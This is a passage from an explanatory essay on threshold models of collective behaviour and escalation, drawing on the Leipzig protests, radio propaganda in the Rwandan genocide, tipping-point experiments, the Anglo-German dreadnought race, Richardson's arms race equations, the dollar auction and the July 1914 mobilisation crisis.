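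The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in November and December 1990 to find out what had motivated people to march. Many said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Opp's team thought that people had marched because they overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the answers did not show whether the belief was mistaken. The respondents also knew by then that the protests had succeeded, and they might have answered differently after a failure.

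Emigration and a familiar meeting place and time may have mattered as much as the size of the crowd. Tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West that summer through neighbouring countries. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff argued that the exodus gave those who stayed something to rally around, although emigration might be expected to weaken protest by removing the most discontented people. Lohmann notes that, according to Opp and his colleagues, Leipzigers already knew where and when to find other protesters. They could gather outside the church on a Monday without anybody organising it.

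### Rwanda in 1994

Whereas the government in Leipzig made it dangerous to join the crowd, Rwanda's government encouraged people to join in murder in 1994. On 6 April, unknown attackers shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana, who belonged to the Hutu majority. Hutu extremists took control of the government within days and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi, a minority of about 10 percent. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people before Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government in July.

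The most popular radio station, RTLM, called on Hutus to kill Tutsis and made it clear that the new government would not punish them for doing so. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people these broadcasts drew into the violence. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in an almost random pattern, so he calculated how much of each village could receive the station and compared this with the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He used reception rather than actual listening because keen listeners might have been more violent anyway.

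The court records covered about 77,000 people in a category that he took to represent militia violence and 432,000 in a category for less organised individual violence. Participation was 12 to 13 percent higher for each additional standard deviation of radio coverage, or about 23 percent of a village's area. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception by itself does not seem to explain the difference.

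Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to the broadcasts, roughly 10 percent of the total. About 22,000 of them were militia members, of whom 6,000 joined because of reception in their own village and 16,000 because of reception in neighbouring villages. This suggests that violence spread from village to village after the broadcasts had set it off.

Individual violence did not spread to neighbouring villages in this way. This pattern fits organised recruitment better than the idea that ordinary Rwandans killed because they saw others killing. Yanagizawa-Drott cites interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential local people, who then recruited others face to face in nearby villages.

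In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) questioned the estimate. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech campaign group, pointed out that the study measured where people could hear the station, not who listened. In the median community, only a tenth of the area had reception. Danning also found that reception data did not improve the model's predictions of participation in communities it had not been fitted to.

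Neither point rules out an effect. An imprecise measure of listening would normally make a real effect look smaller, not create a false one. Broadcasts that explain a tenth of the violence may also do little to improve a prediction when villages differ in many other ways. But the failed prediction is a good reason not to treat 51,000 as a precise count.

Danning's explanation of the apparent spread between villages matters more for the threshold model. RTLM sometimes told listeners where particular people were hiding. Militia members might have gone to a neighbouring community to kill someone the station had named, and the courts there would then have prosecuted them. This would raise the neighbouring community's recorded violence even if none of its residents had joined in. Yanagizawa-Drott's category of militia violence also included officials, planners and people accused of rape, so it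 only approximates militia membership.

The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, thought the radio played a smaller part. He concluded that it directly caused a limited number of killings and mainly encouraged and coordinated people who were already important locally. In his view, the broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* argues that an estimate of the radio's average effect cannot refute this. Better reception might have raised participation only because militias, soldiers and officials were already organising the killing.

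Many people also joined because they were afraid to refuse. Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006), who most often said they took part because of pressure from other Hutus. Prisoners have a motive to say they were forced, but their accounts fit what is known about how the killing took place. Straus had found earlier that killers usually acted in groups, averaging 116 people, and that militias and other armed men probably did most of the killing, though they were a small minority of those present.

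A threshold model can include coercion. If a gang punishes men who stay at home, refusing becomes more dangerous as the gang grows, so more men join as others do. From a distance, this looks just like imitation. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop the violence, because a man who joins out of fear may stay at home if someone can protect him from the gang, which jamming the radio would not do.

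### How large a committed minority needs to be

In Granovetter's model, a few people who act regardless of what others do can change a whole crowd's behaviour. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and three colleagues measured how many such people it takes. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and suggested a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

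The researchers then brought in people who always used a different name and made up between 15 and 35 percent of the group. Minorities that reached about 25 percent got most of the others to switch to the new name, while smaller ones failed. In one comparison, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

The result confirms that a small difference in numbers can change a whole group's behaviour, but 25 percent is not a general law. Participants' only reason to prefer one name to another was to match each other. Heal and Kunreuther showed how much the size of the minority needed to tip a group depends on the payoffs. In one of their games, each of ten players earns 0.5 by keeping an old behaviour or, by switching to a new one, earns 1 for every other player who has switched. One committed player is enough to make everyone else switch, but five are needed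 if the old behaviour pays 4.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested a case in which people did have preferences in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021). Participants chose repeatedly between two options and paid a penalty when their choice differed from other people's. The researchers gradually changed the payoffs so that the group would do better to switch from the option it had started with. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would switch in 96 percent of cases.

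Many groups stayed with the worse option. This happened even when participants themselves set the penalty for not conforming, because they set it too high. Most groups switched when the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding that change would benefit them. The people who switched first tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

The high success rate depended on knowing the payoffs, which the researchers had set themselves but which nobody knows for a real crowd.

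Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli later replaced the people with AI language models in a similar naming game, described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Committed minorities could overturn an established name there too, but the size they needed varied between models.

### Why these events are hard to predict

A survey of a city's average willingness to riot would not be enough to predict a riot. Granovetter imagined a city in which each threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. If a crowd matched the city exactly, all 100 people would riot. But 37 percent of random crowds contain no instigator, someone with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 percent contain one instigator and nobody who would join a lone rioter. More than half of all crowds therefore produce at most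 one rioter, although they come from the same city and have a similar average willingness to riot.

Two cities with identical populations can therefore have very different histories. A larger city may also have more riots because it has more chances to have one. If one street incident in ten turns into a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a riot, while a city with ten incidents has a 35 percent chance. Granovetter suggested that this might help explain why American cities with larger Black populations had more disorders in the 1960s, even if their residents were no more willing to riot than people elsewhere.

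Friendships also affect whether people join a riot. Suppose that 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting and a bystander has a threshold of 50 percent. He has 15 friends among the rioters and five among the others. If he gives friends twice as much weight as strangers, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins in. In Granovetter's simulations, however, friendships stopped riots more often than they started them. When he added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

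People can also hide the attitudes a forecaster needs to know. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Kuran found that the Shah's opponents had not foreseen his fall either. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. After a revolution, people no longer need to hide their discontent, so historians find plenty of evidence of it and the outcome looks inevitable.

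Researchers can infer thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined, but using thresholds to make predictions is harder. David Dozier tried to predict the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages, in a 1977 thesis that Granovetter describes. He used data from 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their circumstances, and then predicted what would happen in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more. However, some of the information he used would not have been available in advance.

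Even if we know exactly what people want, we may not be able to predict the outcome. In a small model by Lohmann, ten people would each gain 1 if a regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each person knows how much they would lose by taking part, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, but not how much the others would lose. A person joins if that loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two others join, because only then does their choice decide whether the regime falls.

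The model has three equilibria. In one, nobody joins, because nobody expects anyone else to. In another, each person has a 3.6 percent chance of joining, and the regime falls about one time in 200. In the third, each has a 28 percent chance of joining, and the regime falls 57 percent of the time. The three equilibria have the same benefits and range of costs, and differ only in what people expect of one another.

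## The battleship race before 1914

The ten people in Lohmann's model have to guess what the others will do. Governments that built battleships before 1914 also had to guess what their rivals would do, even though they all published their naval budgets. A battleship usually took two years or more to build, so a navy had to order ships to match the fleet its rival might have by the time the new ships were ready.

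In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that people began to measure navies by their number of "dreadnoughts". Britain had the largest fleet of older battleships, but each dreadnought that another country launched made this lead less important.

Germany began a large naval expansion in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). A fleet that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected it to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. A 1906 law provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the British navy,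 told Parliament that the two laws had raised Germany's expected naval spending between 1908 and 1917 from £11.3 million a year to £20.4 million (Hansard, 1911).

The table counts the dreadnoughts in each year's building programme, including battle cruisers, a faster type. The figures come from a list in Hansard that Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, gave to Parliament. They leave out two ships that New Zealand and Australia paid for.

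| Programme year | British ships | German ships | British lead in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

At first, British spending on new ships and armaments fell, from £13.0 million in 1904–05 to £8.5 million in 1908–09, while German spending rose from £4.3 million to £7.8 million, according to another return in Hansard (1911). The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Conservative opposition, said the Liberal government had cut its programme because of the Hague peace conference. These years were the closest the race came to testing what happens when one side holds back alone. The test was not clean, because Britain still had far more battleships and Germany started with no dreadnoughts,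 so Germany might have built them at the same pace whatever Britain did.

### The scare of 1909

By early 1909 the British Admiralty knew that Germany had promised contracts for some of the next year's ships and that the arms maker Krupp had greatly enlarged its works. The government asked Parliament for four dreadnoughts and for the power to order four more if necessary. Balfour calculated that by December 1910 Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts and Britain only ten. His party demanded all eight ships at once and moved a vote of censure.

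In the debate recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), neither side accused Germany of lying. Germany had told Britain that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. The member who moved the motion accepted that Germany meant this, but argued that intentions can change within months, so Britain had to prepare for what Germany was able to build. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, also believed the statement, but pointed out that Germany could keep to it while stockpiling gun mountings that would let it build faster later. Britain was expanding its own capacity to make gun mountings for the same reason.

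This was a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make others less safe. A larger gun factory protected a country against a sudden burst of battleship building by its rival, but also enabled the country to start such a burst itself.

The government ordered the four extra ships in January 1910. Churchill's list shows that the forecast of German strength had been far too high. In December 1910 Britain had the ten completed dreadnoughts that Balfour expected, but Germany had only four, with a fifth on trials. At the end of 1912 Germany had 13 in commission, one of them still on trials. The German statement was accurate, but British ministers could not check it in 1909. Grey wanted the two admiralties to exchange shipbuilding information, which would have served the same purpose as Schelling's weapons checks.

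### What each government thought it would lose

Grey told the Commons that it would do no good at all for Britain alone to give up the competition, and that Britain might become the "conscript appendage of some stronger Power". He argued that Britain's army was too small to threaten Germany's independence, even if the British navy controlled the sea, but that Germany's army was large enough for a German victory at sea to put Britain's independence at risk.

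Germany had less to fear from defeat at sea, but stopping would have meant abandoning its bid for equality, which was the purpose of the fleet. Many Germans also feared that Britain was planning a surprise attack. Grey called this "a most wild apprehension", though he admitted that debates like the one he was speaking in encouraged it. He also understood why Germany would not sign an agreement. Britain would accept only one that kept its navy superior, and German ministers would have had to explain to their public why they had helped Britain stay ahead.

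According to Grey, the Germans maintained that they would build the same number of dreadnoughts whether Britain built 100 or stopped building. If this was true, going ahead was Germany's dominant choice. Britain's choice depended more on what Germany did. Grey said that British spending would fall if German spending fell, as long as Britain stayed ahead. The race was therefore not a standard prisoner's dilemma. Tirpitz probably would not have preferred mutual restraint to the race either, because the only restraint on offer would have kept Germany in second place.

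In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any future European war, and Britain wanted a large cut in German shipbuilding. Neither would agree to the other's demand. Successive German chancellors had wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz was able to block one.

Germany fell behind because Britain could raise more money. Britain planned to spend £17.6 million on new ships and armaments in 1911–12, compared with Germany's £11.7 million. Total British naval spending rose from £31.3 million in 1907–08 to £52.8 million in 1913–14, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. Churchill told Parliament that the whole German naval budget was about £22 million in 1911–12 (Hansard, 1912). That was roughly half of Britain's. New taxes in the Liberals' 1909 budget helped to pay for Britain's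 increase, but the budget caused a constitutional crisis. The German government found it much harder to raise taxes, and a growing number of critics wanted to spend the money on the army.

The drop to two German ships in 1912–13 is weaker evidence of surrender than it seems, because Grey had already told the Commons in 1909 that German output was due to fall. The stronger evidence is that Germany stayed at four ships a year when Britain went from two to eight. By 1914-1918-online's count, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction when the war began, and Germany had 26.

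### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out his equations for two countries with arms *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. Each unit of the other country's arms raises this rate by *k*, and each unit of the first country's own arms lowers it by *a* because of the burden they impose. The constant *g* stands for grievances that would make the country arm even if its neighbour had no weapons. The second equation describes the other country in the same way, with rates *l* and *b* and grievance *h*.

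To extend the model to *n* identical states, let each state react to the combined arms of the other *n* − 1. If all of them have the same level of arms, *x*, then each state's arms change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*

The arms stop changing when the right side is zero, which happens at

*x* = *g* / (*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*)

If the grievance is positive, this level exists only when (*n* − 1)*k* is less than *a*. It is then stable, because arms above the level shrink and arms below it grow. If (*n* − 1)*k* is at least *a*, the reaction to rivals always matches or outweighs the burden, and arms grow without limit. The same condition applies if the states start with different amounts, because the gap between any two of them shrinks at the rate *a* + *k*.

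Suppose that *a* = 1, *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 1:

| Number of states | Reaction to rivals, (*n* − 1)*k* | Arms per state | Total arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.2 | no limit | no limit |

The five states are no more hostile or easily alarmed than the two, but each has four rivals to react to instead of one. Any two of them would settle at 1.43 without the others. Smith notes that even three states can be unstable when every pair would be stable alone, as would happen here if *k* were 0.6.

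Close to the limit, one state's grievance can also raise the total by far more than the arms that state would add on its own. Suppose one of the four states acquires a new grievance that would lead it to add 1 unit of arms if it had no rivals. The four states' total then grows by 10 units, as it did for the two rivals who matched nine-tenths of each other's additions. The aggrieved state adds about 3.1 units and each of the others about 2.3.

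### What the equations leave out

Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments in the model do not make choices, anticipate a rival's reply or consider treaties. The burden *a* partly reflects cost, but the model has no fixed budget, whereas real states cannot spend without limit. The model also does not include a decision to go to war, and one of Richardson's critics observed that infinite spending on arms would more naturally mean bankruptcy than war.

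Small changes in what states react to can also reverse the result. Richardson considered a version in which each state responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, instead of to the rival's total. Lecture notes from Florida State University show that this version always settles down, so Richardson thought it inadequate, since arms races do occur. Delays matter too, because a navy may be responding to a programme its rival adopted years earlier. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows that, in a modified two-country model, a steady level of arms can give way to repeated cycles at critical delays.

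Richardson thought that military spending before the First World War supported his model, because the combined spending of the two alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith points out that arms industries and other pressures inside each country could produce the same curve even if neither side reacted to the other. Later statistical studies found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

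The dreadnought figures fit the model only for Britain. Britain reacted strongly in 1909, but Germany kept to its timetable both when the British programme fell to two ships and when it rose to eight. In Richardson's terms, grievance seems to explain German building better than reaction does.

### The dollar auction

People can also escalate to absurd totals when they do stop to think. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik published a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid and gets nothing. Suppose two people outbid each other by 5 cents at a time until one has bid 95 cents and the other 90. The lower bidder loses 90 cents by stopping, but breaks even if a bid of one dollar wins. If the lower bidder makes that bid, the other can either stop and lose 95 cents or bid $1.05 and perhaps lose only 5 cents. By the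 time the bids reach $3.00 and $2.95, the two people owe $5.95 between them for one dollar.

Both bidders have the same reason to continue at every step. A new bid risks 10 more cents, because it has to exceed the other person's last bid, and it wins a dollar if the other person gives up. Bidding again is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the other person will now stop is above 10 percent. Earlier bids don't affect this calculation, because a bidder who stops has to pay them anyway. But neither person would have made a first bid if they had known where the auction would end.

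Building a navy to challenge the strongest fleet is like bidding in an auction where the loser also pays, because the navy may cost nearly as much as the winner's and still fail in its purpose. Once Germany had paid for half of the fleet, the next four ships could look cheap compared with giving up. The analogy is imperfect because a losing bidder gets nothing, while Germany kept its ships.

Continuing is not a dominant choice in the auction either, because a bidder who is certain that the other will never stop should drop out immediately. Britain's eight ships and new taxes gave Germany good reason to believe that Britain would never stop. Clear-headed observers in both countries soon saw that the race was decided, but German navy leaders were still struggling to admit it in 1914.

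### Agreements among several states

Britain and Germany needed each other's consent to end their race. With more rivals, some may be able to start holding back without the rest. *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) analyses a prisoner's dilemma among three states. Each state that holds back loses 1 and produces a benefit of 2, which all three share equally. If none hold back, each gets 0, and if all do, each gets 1. If only two hold back, they get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3.

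More generally, suppose there are *n* states, and each one that holds back gives up 1 unit and creates *r* units of benefit, split equally among all *n*. If *m* states hold back, each of them gets *rm*/*n* and gives up 1, so they come out ahead when *m* is larger than *n*/*r*. The smallest such *m* is the size of the smallest viable coalition. In the example, *n*/*r* is 1.5, so two states are enough. If *r* were below 1.5, no pair could gain without the third.

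A viable pair can then persuade the third state to join by offering it a share of the joint payoff. If all three hold back, their payoffs total 3, so the pair can offer the outsider 5/3, more than the 4/3 it gets by staying out. That leaves 2/3 for each original member, twice what each had before. Norman Schofield showed that a viable coalition that can share its gains this way can grow until it includes everyone. Zagare draws on this result and compares the process to the bargaining that produced the naval limits of 1922.

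But the pair has to stay together long enough to make the offer. Either member would gain 1/3 by breaking the agreement, though a common threat might keep them from doing so. Governments also cannot always transfer the benefits of disarmament as easily as money. Zagare concluded that states can rationally end an arms race of this kind only under quite restrictive conditions.

### Arms races and war

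After the war, Grey wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war." The political scientist Michael Wallace tested this idea in 1979 using 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which the countries had been in an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Wallace's figures drew heavy criticism. He had divided large wars into pairs of opponents, so the First World War counted many times. His measure could also register an arms race when only one side was building up rapidly. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different rules and required both sides to be arming. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without such a build-up.

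Susan Sample later compared the competing methods and concluded that arms races did make disputes more likely to end in war. Some later findings suggest that nuclear weapons may reduce this danger. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether they cause wars. Two countries that expect to fight each other have a reason to arm, so an arms race may be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for studies that could tell whether the connection is direct, indirect or spurious. Most wars seem to start without an arms race. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some.

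Some build-ups may prevent wars. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that the Second World War happened because Britain, France and the United States failed to out-arm Germany, Italy and Japan. Wallace and Diehl could not have measured this effect well, because they began with disputes that had already broken out and so left out cases where a country armed so heavily that nobody dared to challenge it.

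The naval race does not clearly support either side of this argument. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, relations between Britain and Germany had improved considerably by 1913, when Britain was comfortably ahead. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war in 1914. But it left both countries distrustful, and losing it added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world. Bönker considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914.

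## July 1914 and the fear of moving second

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Less than six weeks later, Europe's five strongest powers were at war. The most important military step towards war was mobilisation, in which a country called up its reservists and sent them by train to the frontier. Mobilisation multiplied the size of an army in about two weeks.

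| Date | Decision | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even if Russia intervenes | Support only limited demands |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept terms it expects Serbia to refuse | Set terms Serbia could accept |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the terms, and Austria-Hungary mobilises against it | Negotiate over the rest |
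| 25–26 July | Russia secretly begins preparing to mobilise | Wait, and risk a late start |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Accept mediation |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Austria-Hungary | Rely on diplomacy to protect Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Germany too | Leave its German frontier unprepared |
| 31 July | Germany gives Russia 12 hours to stop and asks France to promise neutrality | Keep negotiating while Russia mobilises |
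| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise, and Germany declares war on Russia | Mobilise but stay on the defensive |
| 2–3 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium and declares war on France | Fight only in the east |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | Britain stays neutral |

Some of these alternatives were harder to choose than they look. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) describes how Russia's leaders announced a mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone, then heard from their generals that no plan for one existed. Improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables and might leave the army unable to mobilise against Germany afterwards. Germany's only real plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. When the Kaiser asked to send the whole army east instead, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the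 general staff, replied that the deployment of millions "cannot be improvised".

### Why waiting can look dangerous

Armies create the same security dilemma as the British and German gun factories, because an army that can defend a frontier can usually cross it too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with putting bars on a house's windows, which alarms only burglars. Governments in this dilemma may also stop thinking about mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen near the border of Persia and Afghanistan if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building one. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned that neither country might build one.

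The dilemma is worse when attackers have the advantage than when defenders do. If defenders have it, a government that fears attack can dig trenches and wait, and so can its neighbours. If attackers have it, the best protection may be to attack first. This is *pre-emption*, acting first because one expects the other side to act and fears being second.

A small game shows how the fear works. Two states each choose whether to wait or strike, and each receives one of these payoffs:

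| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −5 |
| Strike | 2 | −3 |

Both states prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, so neither has reason to strike a rival who will certainly wait. But if a state thinks the other will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 3 − 8*p*, and striking is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 2 − 5*p*. Striking is better when *p* is above one third.

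If each side sees a 30 percent chance that the other will strike, waiting is worth 0.6 and striking 0.5, so both wait. At 36 percent, waiting is worth 0.12 and striking 0.2, so both strike. The rise of six percentage points leaves each side with −3 instead of 3. The game is a stag hunt with a tipping point in the players' expectations.

Schelling (1980), in a chapter that began as *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Intuitively, these layers of suspicion would turn a small danger into a large one.

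Schelling found that fear does not build gradually between two calculating players. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. In the game above, if that chance is below one third for both, each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so neither becomes more afraid. If it is above one third for even one player, the other decides to strike first, and the player who foresees this strikes too. The danger therefore either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty. It grows by degrees only if fear makes people more likely to shoot. Each person's nervousness then increases the other's, much as each side's arms increase the other's in Richardson's equations.

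Small changes in the payoffs can make the game much safer or more dangerous:

| Change | Chance of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Being struck while waiting costs 4, not 5 | 50% |
| Being struck while waiting costs 3 | Never |
| Striking first pays 2.5, not 2 | 20% |
| Striking first pays 4 | Striking is always better |

In the third row, a strong defence ensures that a state does no worse by waiting for an attack than by meeting it with its own, so it never gains by pre-empting. Schelling also saw that a state might benefit from paying for its rival's alarm system, because a rival that cannot be surprised has less reason to shoot first. In the last row, a state prefers a successful attack to peace, so striking is its dominant choice. If both states have these payoffs, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the argument about 1914 is about whether Germany's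 leaders preferred a successful attack to peace.

### The cult of the offensive

Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger by 1914, yet European armies increasingly planned to attack. Van Evera called this faith in attack the cult of the offensive. The French general Ferdinand Foch offered a mathematical proof that better guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. Foch left out the fact that the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from cover.

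Officers who believed in attacking also believed that a day's delay could be disastrous. Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, told his government that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it waited after German preparations began. Moltke told Austria-Hungary that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Russian and French leaders also feared that Germany could do much of its mobilisation in secret. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, seems to have thought that Russia could do the same, until the German ambassador brought one of the red posters announcing the call-up to his ministry.

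In practice, secrecy gained little time. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. The German government had reliable confirmation by 11.45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Van Evera estimated that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first instead of letting its rival do so. By Joffre's figures, that lead amounted to between 20 and 48 miles of ground. German troops advanced farther than that into France in August, but France did not collapse.

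Van Evera concluded only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". Governments tried to hide four of the five military steps he thought might have been pre-emptive: Russia's early preparations, its general mobilisation, France's early preparations and Germany's planned surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège. The secrecy suggests they valued a head start. But Russia announced its partial mobilisation, and France delayed full mobilisation until Germany had sent its ultimatums. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner.

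Governments also had a political reason to move second. French leaders wanted Germany to declare war first, so that their own public and Britain would see France as the victim. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to mobilise first for the same reason. The pre-emption game leaves this motive out. The motive made waiting more attractive than the generals' warnings suggested, though it did not make war less likely once a government had decided it was coming.

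In August 1914 the armies rushed to attack, but the British and German navies prepared to defend themselves. As Jervis noted, admirals knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would inflict heavy losses on a fleet attacking an enemy's harbours.

### How a Balkan war became a general one

Austria-Hungary's quarrel was with Serbia, but alliances brought in countries that had no direct part in it. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared such allies to prisoners chained together, who all go over the cliff if one of them does. They argued that this happens when there are several great powers and their leaders expect attackers to win quickly. Each power then fears that its ally will be defeated before it can help, leaving it to face the enemy alone, so it has to join the fight at once, even if the ally started it recklessly. When leaders expect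 defenders to hold out, as British and French leaders did in the 1930s, they are more inclined to let others do the fighting.

Bethmann Hollweg described this fear in November 1912. He said that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, Germany must stand beside it "regardless of the cause", or Germany might later have to fight with only a weakened Austria at its side. France had similar worries about Russia. During the July crisis, President Raymond Poincaré was upset to learn that Russia had decided to advise the Serbs not to resist an Austrian invasion, and called it a black day for the alliance.

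Alliances could also make a particular dispute attractive as an occasion for war. German leaders saw an advantage in a war that began in the Balkans because Austria-Hungary would have to take part, which it might not do if the quarrel were over a colony. French leaders had the same reason to take a firm line over the Serbian dispute, since Russia would certainly fight for Serbia. Alliances did not force countries to fight, however. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but declared itself neutral.

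More countries also meant more chances for somebody to start a war. Suppose five states are in a crisis and each has an independent 10 percent chance of setting off a general war. The chance that none does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance of war is 41 percent. With two states it would be 19 percent. To bring the risk for five states down to 10 percent, each would have to keep its own chance to about 2 percent.

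The number of rivals also affects the decision to pre-empt. If a state has one rival that is 10 percent likely to strike, the risk is far below the game's one-third threshold for striking first. With four such rivals, the chance that at least one strikes is 34 percent. If a surprise attack by any of them would be equally damaging, the state is then slightly better off striking first, even though it does not consider any single rival very dangerous.

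Countries in a real crisis do not act independently. If the same event would provoke all five, the combined risk could be close to 10 percent instead of 41. One country's preparations can also raise the risk by giving others a reason to prepare. The calculation is most useful as a warning that a group of governments can be much more dangerous than its average member.

### Did Germany want the war?

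In books published in 1961 and 1969, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had deliberately used the crisis to start a war for the domination of Europe, rejecting the idea that Europe had stumbled into it. Part of his evidence was a meeting on 8 December 1912 at which Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". The navy was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to postpone the war.

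In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate with Jervis and other colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's evidence. Fischer had cited a memorandum Bethmann Hollweg wrote six days after the meeting as evidence that the chancellor responded to it by urging that the nation be prepared psychologically for a great war. But in the memorandum, Bethmann Hollweg called the army's and navy's new proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first sight and forbade any press campaign for them. Stephen Schuker replied that Trachtenberg had greatly exaggerated the faults in Fischer's use of evidence and that most of Fischer's readings were still convincing.

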